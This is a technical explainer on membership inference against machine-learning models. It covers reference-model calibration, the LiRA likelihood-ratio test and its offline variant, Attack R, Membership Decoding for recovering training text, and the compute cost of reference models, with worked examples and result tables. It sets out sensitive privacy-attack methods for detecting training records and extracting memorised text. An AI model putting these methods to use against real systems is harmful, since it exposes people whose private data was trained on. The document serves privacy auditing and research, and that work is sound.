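Carlini and colleagues wrote that one could train a second model on separate data, but they used the smaller GPT-2 models instead and conjectured that these have less capacity to memorize rare text. The ratio then picks out text that only the larger model memorized. If both models memorized a text, both losses are low and the ratio gives little or no sign of memorization.

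If the reference model trained without the kettles sentence, the sentence's calibrated score is the reference loss minus the target loss, 5.4 − 3.9 = 1.5. If the reference model had also trained on the sentence and partly learned it, its loss might be 4.6, and the score would be 0.7. If it had learned the sentence as well as the target did, the score would be zero, even though the sentence is a member.

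The GPT-2 paper has some evidence on when this happens. Carlini and colleagues found a single web page in the training data that listed many Reddit links, each a different number of times. They prompted the models with the beginning of such a link and sampled 10,000 continuations. GPT-2 XL produced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times, and GPT-2 Small produced none. When they also supplied the first six characters of each link's random code and searched more thoroughly, Small produced one link, which occurred 359 times.

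So the conjecture holds for text that appears a few dozen times in the training data, but begins to fail for text that appears hundreds of times. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) later found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization increases with both model size and the number of copies in the training data. The effect of model size supports using a smaller model as the reference, but the effect of repetition suggests that the smaller model will be least useful for the most heavily repeated text.

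A reference model that has memorized the same text as the target model filters that text out. This helps someone looking for leaked private information, who does not want a list of software licences. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* uses the ratio to separate trivial from non-trivial memorization in this way. But someone who wants to know whether a given document was in the training data gets the wrong answer for any document that both models memorized.

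Choosing a model from a different developer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Duan and colleagues point out that a reference model should be trained on data from the same distribution as the target's, but largely separate from it. They add that developers of large models tend to collect whatever is on the web, so their datasets overlap. An attacker may therefore unknowingly use a reference model that was trained on the sample being tested.

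Duan and colleagues tried several existing models as references for Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and kept the one that worked best, StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2. Against the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, subtracting the reference model's loss gave an AUC of 0.558 on the Pile as a whole, compared with 0.513 for LOSS and 0.515 for zlib. On GitHub code, the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.678 to 0.559. Overlapping training data could cause this drop, but it could also happen if the reference model and Pythia have high loss on different code.

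### A reference model that excludes the record

An OUT model avoids the problem because it is trained without the record. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer has published its data and training order. They replaced about 0.2% of the data with documents of their own. Their reference is the developer's released model, which comes close to the ideal case because it was trained on the same data in the same order except for these replacements.

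They chose the documents in pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and used a coin flip to decide which one of each pair to insert. For 4,832 pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once. The table gives the AUC for telling the inserted documents from their partners:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Target's loss alone | 0.519 |
| zlib ratio | 0.517 |
| Difference from the model as it was before the last stage | 0.603 |
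| Difference from the released model | 0.767 |

zlib did best in the GPT-2 study but is barely better than guessing here. The two tests ask for different things. The GPT-2 team searched 600,000 samples for the most extreme cases of memorization, many of them text that the model had seen repeatedly. Banaei and colleagues tested ordinary documents that the model had seen once, and made sure that members and non-members were equally difficult.

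The model from before the last stage is also an OUT model, since it had not seen the inserted documents. Its AUC is much lower because it also lacks everything else the target learned in the last stage, so excluding the record is not enough to make a good reference model. Even with the released model as the reference, the attack identified only 3.8% of the members at an FPR of 1%, using one threshold for all documents. A real attacker would not have a reference model this close to the target.

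### Comparing the models token by token

The 2021 method compares two models after the text is complete. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) uses the comparison during generation to choose each token. The attacker already has the beginning of a training document and wants the next ten tokens.

Greedy decoding, the usual way to generate a continuation, always takes the most probable token, so it fails to reproduce the true text if even one true token ranks second. Chen and Shokri define k as the number of the ten positions where the target's most probable token is wrong, given the true text up to that point. For Pythia-6.9B, k was 0 for 10.5% of training sequences, 1 for 8.2% and 2 for 10.6%.

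Their method, Membership Decoding, looks at the target's 20 most probable tokens at each step and takes the one with the highest score:

score(v) = 2 × p(v) / ((1 + α) × q(v) + (1 − α))

Here p(v) is the target's probability for token v and q(v) is the reference model's. Following Bayes' rule, the score divides p(v) by the probability of v under models in general. Chen and Shokri treat half of those models as OUT models, with probability q(v), and half as IN models, whose probability they place between q(v) and 1, at α × q(v) + (1 − α). They set α to 0.5. The average of the two probabilities is half the denominator above. With α = 1, the score becomes the plain ratio p(v)/q(v).

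Some invented probabilities show why the plain ratio does badly:

| Candidate token | Target | Reference | Ratio | Difference | Score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| The true token | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| A stray token | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding selects the common word. The ratio selects the stray token because the reference model gives it almost no probability. The term (1 − α) in the score's denominator prevents this. The difference between the target and reference probabilities selects the right token here, but it goes wrong when the true token is itself a common word. Suppose the target and reference models give the true token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, and another token 0.20 and 0.02. The difference is larger for the other token (0.18 against 0.05), while the score is still higher for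 the true one (0.88 against 0.75).

Chen and Shokri tested 1,000 training documents from each of seven parts of the Pile, with the smallest Pythia model, Pythia-70m, as the reference. These are the shares of ten-token continuations that each method recovered exactly from Pythia-6.9B, averaged over the seven parts:

| Wrong tokens under greedy decoding (k) | Greedy | Ratio | Difference | Membership Decoding |
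|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The greedy column follows from the definition of k. Membership Decoding recovers some sequences that greedy decoding can't, but loses about one in eight of those that greedy decoding gets right. Weighted by how common each value of k is in each part of the Pile, it recovers about 10.2% of all sequences, slightly fewer than greedy decoding's 10.5%, so its benefit is that it recovers different sequences. An attacker could run both methods, but would need a way to choose between their continuations.

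The results were similar for α between 0.25 and 0.75, and the method also beat the ratio and the difference on two other model families, OPT and OLMo. In each case the reference was the smallest model in the target's family. Pythia-70m was also trained on the Pile, so it is an IN model for the sequences in the test, but Chen and Shokri treat it as an OUT model based on the 2021 conjecture that smaller models memorize less. For commercial models without a small public relative, they suggest training a reference model on public data with the provider's published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but their experiments cover only models with public weights.

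## Estimating a score distribution for each record

A single reference model gives one estimate of a record's difficulty, and averaging several models makes that estimate steadier. Neither the single score nor the average measures how much the record's score varies from model to model or how far training on the record would move it, and records differ a lot in both.

In an invented example, the target model's score is 3 on each of three records, where a higher score means a better prediction. OUT models average 2 on each record, so subtracting that average gives each a calibrated score of 1. The table adds each record's average score under IN models and the standard deviation of its scores, which is the same for IN and OUT models.

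| Record | OUT average | IN average | Standard deviation | Calibrated score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | about 3,000 |
| Erratic | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Easily memorized | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

If scores are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a model trained on the record is to give a score of 3 than a model trained without it. OUT models almost never reach 3 on the steady record, so the score is very strong evidence of membership. They often reach 3 on the erratic record, so the same score is weaker evidence there. Training on the easily memorized record usually raises its score to about 5, so a score of 3 is evidence against membership, even though it is above the OUT average.

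In the paper that introduced LiRA, Carlini and colleagues found large differences of this kind between real images. They added 1,000 images from other sources to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained many models with and without each image. For each image, they divided the gap between its IN and OUT averages by the sum of the two standard deviations. The result was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for ImageNet pictures of the same classes, larger still for CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, and largest for CIFAR-10 pictures with wrong labels.

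### The likelihood-ratio test

For a record x, there are two distributions over models. One comes from drawing a random dataset, adding x and training on it, and the other comes from doing the same without x. The target model f came from one of the two, and the attacker has to decide which. The natural quantity to compute is

Λ(f) = p(f | trained with x) / p(f | trained without x)

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, at any given FPR, no test has a higher TPR than one that puts a threshold on this ratio. This result is called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Roughly, the FPR limits how many false positives a test can produce, so the test should flag the outcomes that add the most true positives per false positive.

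Nobody can compute Λ(f) for a neural network, because p is a density over all of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with its loss on x. Each of the two distributions is then over a single number, so an attacker can estimate them by training models and recording their losses on x.

Under the assumptions of Sablayrolles and colleagues, this step loses nothing, because the best attack depends on the model only through its loss on x. Those assumptions may not hold exactly. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers and found that an attacker who sees every label's probability does better than one who sees only the correct label's probability.

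### LiRA step by step

The online version of LiRA works as follows for a record x.

1. Draw a random dataset from the same distribution as the target model's training data.
2. Train an IN model on that dataset with x added, and an OUT model on the dataset without x.
3. Ask each model for its confidence p in the correct label of x, and convert p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, which gives a list of IN scores and a list of OUT scores.
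5. Compute the mean and variance of each list: μ_in, σ_in², μ_out and σ_out².
6. Query the target model on x and convert its confidence to a logit, s.
7. Divide the height of the IN normal curve at s by the height of the OUT normal curve at s.

The result is the membership score:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N(s; μ, σ²) is the density at s of a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

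Training new models for each record would take an enormous amount of computation, so Carlini and colleagues use the same reference models for every record. They train each model on a random half of a large dataset, choosing the halves so that each record is in the training data of exactly half the models. Their main experiments used 256 models, so each record had 128 IN models and 128 OUT models.

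The scores are logits because the last step requires them to be roughly normal. Confidences lie between 0 and 1 and tend to pile up at one end, and losses pile up near zero with a long tail. The logit has no upper or lower limit. When confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by only 0.009, but the logit rises from 4.6 to 6.9. When Carlini and colleagues plotted all three quantities, only the logit's distribution was close to a pair of normal curves.

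The way the attacker computes the logit also matters. When p is very close to 1, rounding errors make 1 − p inaccurate. Adding up the probabilities of all the other labels is more accurate, but this requires the model's full list of probabilities. An attacker who can see the raw outputs from which the model computes its probabilities can instead subtract the largest of the other labels' outputs from the correct label's output, which works about as well. The scores that Carlini and colleagues tried all had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.72, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

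### A worked example

Suppose that an image has an OUT mean of 2 and an IN mean of 5 in logit units, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target model's score is 4.5, which is a confidence of 0.989. That is 0.5 below the IN mean and 2.5 above the OUT mean, so

Λ = exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = exp(3) ≈ 20

A second, easier image has an OUT mean of 6 and an IN mean of 6.5, again with standard deviations of 1. The target model's score is 6.0, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.998. The ratio is exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(0) ≈ 0.9, which is very slight evidence against membership. LOSS would rank the second image above the first, because the target model is more confident about it.

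When the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm of the ratio has a simple form, which Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, uses to compare attacks:

log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out) / σ² × (s − (μ_in + μ_out)/2)

The second factor is the score minus the midpoint between the IN and OUT means. Sablayrolles and colleagues use a per-record threshold close to this midpoint, while Watson and colleagues subtract the OUT mean instead. LiRA also multiplies by the first factor, which is large for records whose scores change by a large and consistent amount when the model trains on them. The two factors are 3 and 1 for the first image, and 0.5 and −0.25 for the second.

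If the standard deviations differ, the formula is longer:

log Λ = log(σ_out/σ_in) + (s − μ_out)²/(2σ_out²) − (s − μ_in)²/(2σ_in²)

The first term depends only on the two spreads. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) studies this formula for Gaussian process regression, a simple kind of model for which LiRA has an exact solution, and attributes LiRA's advantage over LOSS to the first term.

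When the IN and OUT scores have unequal spreads, a very high score can count as evidence against membership. If the OUT scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the IN scores have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, a score of 5 gives a ratio of 12, but a score of 8 gives a ratio of about 0.000005. The record would then look like a certain non-member because the target model predicts it too well. This happens because the narrow IN curve has thin tails, and it seems implausible for real models.

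### The offline attack

Online LiRA requires IN models, so the attacker has to train new models whenever a new batch of records comes in. In the offline variant, the attacker trains only OUT models, ahead of time, and estimates only μ_out and σ_out. Without an IN distribution there is no ratio to compute, so Carlini and colleagues use a one-sided test:

Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > s], where Z is normally distributed with mean μ_out and variance σ_out²

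Pr[Z > s] is the chance that a model trained without the record would give it a higher score than the target model does. For the first image in the worked example, s is 2.5 standard deviations above the OUT mean, so this chance is 0.6% and Λ is 0.994. For the second image, Λ is 0.5.

Offline LiRA accounts for the spread of the scores but not for the effect of training. In the table of three records, it gives the steady record 0.99997, the erratic one 0.69 and the easily memorized one 0.84. The last value is too high, because an attacker without IN models cannot know that training would have raised that record's score to about 5.

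The offline attack is modestly weaker. Carlini and colleagues found that, at an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most 20% lower, in relative terms, than that of the best online attack with the same number of reference models.

Brännvall replaces the missing IN distribution with a general one, estimated from scores on many records. With 64 reference models, this raised the average TPR at 1% FPR from 21.6% to 24.6% over twelve combinations of dataset and model. It did better than offline LiRA on all but the two that used CIFAR-10.

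### Results at a low false-positive rate

Carlini and colleagues re-ran earlier attacks on the same models, using 256 reference models for each attack that used any. The table shows the share of members that each attack found at an FPR of 0.1%. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, they split the text into a million sentences and trained a small version of GPT-2 on half of them for 20 passes.

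| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | not run |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | not run |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| LiRA, online | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the CIFAR-10 result means 84 correct flags for every false one, compared with 13 for subtraction. LiRA's relative lead is wider at an FPR of 0.001%, where it found 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 members and the attacks by Watson and colleagues and by Sablayrolles and colleagues each found at most 0.1%.

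On text, LiRA did barely better than subtraction. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 1.4%, compared with 1.1% for subtraction, and its balanced accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 65.4%.

LiRA also changes which models appear to leak most. In these experiments the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers all fitted their training data perfectly, and the attack's AUC was higher on models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. But at low FPRs the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, even though the CIFAR-10 models generalized much better. Carlini and colleagues also found that one CIFAR-10 model could be 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap.

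### What each component adds

Carlini and colleagues added the ideas behind LiRA to LOSS one at a time on CIFAR-10. Each column starts from LOSS and gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR after each addition.

| Added component | No reference models | OUT models only | IN and OUT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Threshold for each record | not applicable | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Logit scaling | 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
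| Normal curves | not applicable | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Several queries per record | 0.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Logit scaling and repeated queries barely improve the attack without reference models. With OUT models only, logit scaling accounts for most of the gain over plain subtraction, and then dividing by each record's standard deviation adds nothing. So an attacker who uses the method of Watson and colleagues but subtracts logits instead of losses already gets a TPR of 4.7%.

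With IN and OUT models, the large improvement comes from fitting the normal curves. This accounts for both the gap between the means and the spread, and the gap seems to matter more. When Carlini and colleagues used 1,024 reference models and replaced each record's own variances with one pair shared by all records, the TPR fell only from 8.4% to 7.9%. Brännvall likewise found that an attack with separate IN and OUT means for each record, but a single variance for all, did about as well as one that also estimated each record's variance.

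With the same variances for every record, the term log(σ_out/σ_in) is constant and can't affect their ranking. LiRA's advantage on these classifiers therefore does not come mainly from that term, unlike its advantage in Gaussian process regression.

The last row of the table depends on the usual practice of training image classifiers on altered copies of each image, for instance mirrored or shifted by a few pixels, so that the model fits the copies too. The attacker can query the target and reference models on the same kinds of copies and fit a normal distribution with one dimension for each query. For the CIFAR-10 model, each image had 162 possible copies (mirrored or not, and shifted by up to four pixels in each direction).

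| Queries per image | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (original and mirrored) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Mirroring gives most of the benefit, and using more than 18 queries gives no further gain. Carlini and colleagues treat the scores on different copies as independent given the record, although these scores must be correlated.

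### Attack R: counting instead of fitting a curve

In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) developed a similar attack, Attack R, that does not fit a normal distribution. It also trains many OUT models and measures their losses on the record. To get an FPR of α, it sets the record's threshold at the α-percentile of those losses and flags the record as a member if the target model's loss is at or below it. With 1,000 OUT models and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest loss.

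The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the strictest threshold it can use is the lowest of the N reference losses, which corresponds to an FPR of 1/N. Below that loss there are no reference models to count, so the attacker cannot tell a threshold with an FPR of 0.1% from one with an FPR of 0.001%. With the 256 models that Carlini and colleagues used, the limit is about 0.4%, so they gave no result for Attack R at 0.1%. Offline LiRA can set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean for an FPR of 0.1%, whatever the number of models. Carlini and colleagues say this lets them match Attack R with 400 times fewer models.

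Attack R does well on measures that don't depend on such low FPRs. Ye and colleagues tested it on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records sorted into 100 classes, against models trained on 5,000 records. With 1,000 reference models, its AUC was 0.799, compared with 0.752 for an attack with one threshold per class. Attack D, a variant that trains its comparison models to imitate the target model's outputs, had an AUC of 0.821. Ye and colleagues report that their attacks have higher AUCs than LiRA and comparable TPRs at low FPRs.

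Attack R controls the FPR of each record separately. If α is 1%, it wrongly flags a given record for one in a hundred models trained without it. Online LiRA does not control each record's FPR when the attacker applies one threshold to all the ratios. With a threshold of 20 in the worked example, the first image passes when its score is above 4.5, which happens with 0.6% of OUT models. The second image would need a score above 12.25, which practically never happens.

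Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, prove that the FPR measured over all records together is the average of the records' individual FPRs. Uneven rates help an attacker who wants as many correct flags as possible, because if the likelihood ratios are exact, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that one common threshold gives the highest average TPR for a given average FPR. But the average FPR may be far from the rate for any one person's record. Jälkö and colleagues also found that the pooled TPR of online LiRA at 1% FPR was higher than the average TPR of separate tests for each record. The offline score avoids this problem when OUT scores are normally distributed, because the same threshold then gives every record the same FPR.

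### How good is the normal approximation?

Brännvall tested whether each record's logits were normally distributed, using about 128 IN scores and 128 OUT scores per record. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, about 6% of records failed a test that 5% would fail by chance. For another on CIFAR-100, 74% of the IN distributions failed, and many had heavy tails, meaning more extreme scores than a normal distribution would produce. The attacks that assume normal distributions still did best when there were enough reference models. Brännvall attributes this to the target model's score usually falling in the middle of a distribution, where the normal curve fits well.

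*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) gives similar evidence for a related attack. It sorts records into three groups by how closely their IN and OUT scores follow a normal distribution, and reports that the attack's performance declines gradually from the group with the closest fit to the group with the worst.

That explanation is less reassuring for the offline test at very low FPRs, which depends entirely on the tail. Suppose that a record's OUT scores follow a Student t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. An attacker who fits a normal curve and sets the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% would get about 0.5%. This error does not affect published TPRs, because researchers know which records are members and can measure the FPR directly. Someone who uses the fitted curve to judge a single record cannot check the FPR this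 way.

Fitting heavier-tailed distributions in the attack has not helped much so far. Brännvall compared two variants of LiRA that estimate the variances more carefully, one with normal curves and one with Student t curves. With 64 reference models, their average TPRs at 1% FPR were 27.2% and 27.1%, compared with 26.6% for LiRA.

The fitted variances can also be too small even when the shape is right. Jälkö and colleagues point out that researchers usually draw all their training sets from one fixed dataset, so the sets overlap and the models differ less than models trained on fresh data would. If each model trains on N of the N₊ available records, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of data is multiplied by about 1 − N/N₊. Training on a random half of the records, as in LiRA's main experiments, cuts that part by about 50%.

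For two normal distributions with means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1, thresholding the score gives an AUC of 0.76. If the variances are estimated at half their true size, the AUC appears to be 0.84. Jälkö and colleagues found this kind of inflation for classifiers of census records and of medical images, and it grew with N/N₊. Dividing the variances by 1 − N/N₊ removed most of it on the medical images but overcorrected on the census records, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training rather than from the choice of data.

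### Uncertain models are harder to attack

Zhu and colleagues give up the normal curve and model the confidence directly, with a Beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. They use it to work out how the attacker's advantage, the TPR minus the FPR, depends on three properties of the model and the record:

- **Overconfidence:** how much higher the average confidence of IN models is than the true probability of the label.
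- **Data uncertainty:** how unpredictable the label is, even for somebody who knows the true distribution.
- **Model uncertainty:** how much the confidence varies between models trained on different datasets.

The advantage rises with overconfidence and falls with either kind of uncertainty. In one of their settings, for example, OUT models have an average confidence of 0.5 and IN models 0.6. Their model uncertainty parameter is 0.25, which gives the confidences a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the gap of 0.1 is less than half a standard deviation. If the parameter were 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 0.05 and the gap would be two standard deviations.

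This comparison holds the gap fixed, as Zhu and colleagues do when they vary the uncertainty. But the usual way to reduce model uncertainty is to train on more data, which should also reduce the influence of each record. Their check of the Beta distribution is also indirect, because they fitted it to confidences pooled over many images of one class, whereas LiRA needs the distribution for a single image across many models.

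### Text needs more than one number per record

Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, argue that LiRA does poorly on text because it reduces each sequence to one average score. If training on a 128-token text lowers the loss on one surprising token by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss falls by only 0.03, which ordinary variation in the other 127 tokens can easily hide.

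Rossi and colleagues keep the whole list of token losses and fit a normal distribution with one dimension per token. The full version includes the covariance between every pair of tokens, so 128 tokens require more than 8,000 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from a few dozen reference models. They therefore blend the measured covariances with a simple pattern in which all token losses vary equally and independently. They also try sharing one set of variances between the IN and OUT distributions, which doubles the data for each estimate.

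They fine-tuned Pythia 1b on a set of conversations in which people describe themselves, and trained an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on the same data from scratch. For each they trained 64 models, with each of 10,000 test texts in the training data of half of them. They attacked every model in turn, with the other 63 as reference models. These are the TPRs at 0.1% FPR:

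| Scores used | Variances | Pythia 1b | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average per text | separate (plain LiRA) | 8.7% | 0.10% |
| One average per text | shared | 10.0% | 0.18% |
| Each token, no correlations | separate | 21.8% | 0.11% |
| Each token, no correlations | shared | 37.0% | 0.39% |
| Each token, with correlations | separate | 26.3% | 0.45% |
| Each token, with correlations | shared | 31.0% | 1.03% |

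The best attack on Pythia doesn't use the correlations that Rossi and colleagues emphasize. Most of the gain there comes from giving each token its own mean and variance and from sharing the variances between IN and OUT. The correlations help with the LSTM, where every attack is weak.

These results may partly explain why LiRA gained so little on WikiText-103, where Carlini and colleagues also used one loss per sentence. But the effect depends on the text. When Rossi and colleagues inserted sequences of random tokens instead of ordinary conversation, plain LiRA found 95% of them in the Pythia models at an FPR of 0.1%.

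## What the reference models cost

LiRA is expensive because the attacker has to repeat the target's training many times. With N reference models, the cost is

cost = N × (training one reference model) + (N + 1) × records × queries per record × (one query)

A reference model that matches the target in size, data and recipe takes about as much compute to train as the target did, so training N of them takes roughly N times as much.

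The second term, for queries, is often small. Training an image classifier like those in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* passes 25,000 images through the model 200 times, or 5 million passes in total. Each pass takes about three times as much compute as a query, because training also computes gradients. Testing all 50,000 images with 18 queries each takes 900,000 queries per model, or about 6% of the compute used to train it.

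For a language model that reads its training data once, the queries can take much more compute. The same paper estimates that training a GPT-2-style reference model with a billion parameters on 524,000 sequences takes 7.3 hours on one GPU. Computing the model's loss on those sequences, and on an equal number that it did not train on, takes another 4.9 hours. This matters to a researcher who tests every record in the pool, but queries take almost no time for someone checking a thousand documents.

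### What one set of models can serve

Carlini and colleagues train 256 reference models and use them for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Attacking a single image would take the same number of training runs, whereas training 256 separate models for each image would take 12.8 million.

This only works for records the attacker has before training starts. If a new record arrives later, the existing models are all OUT models for it, and the online attack also needs IN models. The attacker can keep the old OUT models but must train perhaps 128 IN models with the record added. Several new records can share those IN models, so waiting to test records in batches reduces the training needed per record. The offline attack uses only OUT models, so it needs no new models.

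An auditor who works for the developer usually has the training set and a held-out set from the start, so they only need to train the reference models once. An outsider who uses the online attack to answer questions about records as they come in has to keep training new reference models, which takes much more compute.

A set of reference models also matches only one training recipe, so a developer who wants to compare the leakage of ten candidate recipes needs ten sets. Researchers who study a recipe rather than a particular released model can save compute by reusing the set, because any model in it can be the target while the others serve as its reference models. Hayes and colleagues did this with 128 language models, which gave them about 64 targets trained on any given text. This reuse doesn't help an auditor of one finished model, who has only that model to test.

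### From a CIFAR-10 classifier to a frontier model

Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 classifier, so training 256 of them one after another takes about 26 hours. The work splits easily across machines. If a batch of records arrives late, training the 128 new IN models for it would take about 13 hours. Other classifiers often take longer. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* reports between 1.8 and 95.8 GPU-hours for 64 reference models, with a median of 20.6, across 37 combinations of image dataset and model design.

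The largest language model that Hayes and colleagues attacked had 1.018 billion parameters. They trained it on 50.9 million texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, or 20.4 billion tokens at roughly 400 per text. Its 128 reference models therefore trained on 2.6 trillion tokens in total. Scaling up the estimate of 7.3 GPU-hours by the number of tokens gives about 280 GPU-hours for each model and 36,000 for all 128, or four years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. At about $2 an hour, the rental price that the research group Epoch AI uses for the newer H100 chip, all 128 would cost around $70,000.

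So a well-funded laboratory can afford 128 reference models at this scale. But 20 billion tokens is very little by current standards, even for a model with a billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B, the open model that Banaei and colleagues studied, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many. Training 128 reference models the same way would mean processing more than 500 trillion tokens.

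Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model xAI released in 2025, took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million, though the estimate rests on public statements by xAI that were often vague. At the same cost each, 128 reference models would cost about $63 billion. For comparison, Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the reference models would cost as much as Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in about a year and a half.

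| Target model | One reference model | Number of models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 6 minutes | 256 | 26 hours |
| 1 billion parameters, 20.4 billion tokens | 280 A100-hours | 128 | 36,000 A100-hours |
| 1 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 55,000 A100-hours | 128 | 7 million A100-hours |
| Grok 4 | 246 million H100-hours | 128 | 31 billion H100-hours |

Many frontier models took less compute to train than Grok 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations, while Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. If cost scales with the number of operations, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, and 128 reference models cost about $13 billion, which is more than any auditor would spend to test one model for leakage.

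### How many models the attack needs

The compute needed is proportional to N, so the obvious way to reduce it is to train fewer models. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues measured the TPR of online LiRA at an FPR of 0.1% for different numbers of reference models, half of them IN and half OUT for each record. The attack got worse quickly as the number of models fell below 64, while the improvement from adding more than 64 tapered off.

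LiRA fails with small sets of reference models because it has to estimate a variance for each record. With 64 models, each record has 32 IN scores and 32 OUT scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 32 of them has a typical error of about 25%. With 8 models, each record has only 4 of each, and the typical error is about 80%.

Underestimating the variance causes false positives. Suppose a record's OUT scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target model gives the record a score of 3.5. An OUT model scores that high about one time in 15, so the score is weak evidence of membership. But four OUT scores can easily lie close together by chance. If the attacker estimates the standard deviation as 0.4 instead of 1, the target's score appears to be 3.75 standard deviations above the mean, which an OUT model would reach only about one time in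 11,000. With four OUT scores, the estimate is 0.4 or lower for about one record in 13. At an FPR of 0.1%, false positives from such records can easily outnumber the genuine detections.

Carlini and colleagues address this by estimating one IN variance and one OUT variance from all records together. These shared estimates use thousands of scores, so they have almost no sampling error, but they are wrong for records whose scores vary unusually much or little. The shared variances gave a stronger attack with fewer than 64 models, while each record's own variance did slightly better with more. The attacker still has to estimate the means separately for every record, and with 4 OUT models, the error in the OUT mean is typically half a standard deviation.

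Each record needs enough IN models and enough OUT models, and a large set can still have too few of one kind. Carlini and colleagues also attacked classifiers that others had trained on CIFAR-10's full training set of 50,000 images. To match these, they trained 256 reference models on random selections of 50,000 of the 60,000 images. Each image then had an average of 213 IN models but only 43 OUT models, and they returned to using the shared variance.

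*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* gives less clear evidence that adding reference models eventually stops helping. It compares LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR with the share of non-members that LOSS can rule out while wrongly ruling out 0.1% of members, which can be measured without reference models. Across image classifiers, LiRA's TPR is roughly proportional to that share, and the ratio between them grows with the number of reference models. The paper measures the ratio for 8 to 64 models and fits a logarithmic curve, which predicts 0.748 for 128 models and 0.875 for 256. On a classifier where LOSS can rule out 20% of non-members, LiRA would then find 15.0% of members with 128 models and 17.5% with 256.

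On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of models adds the same amount to the TPR, so each equal gain takes twice as many extra models as the one before. The two predictions lie outside the range the curve was fitted on, and the TPR can't keep rising this way forever. Still, an auditor who tests with 64 models will probably underestimate how much the strongest attacker could find.

Banaei and colleagues point out that with one OUT reference model and a variance shared by all documents, offline LiRA ranks documents exactly as subtraction does. LiRA therefore has no advantage over subtraction until there are several reference models.

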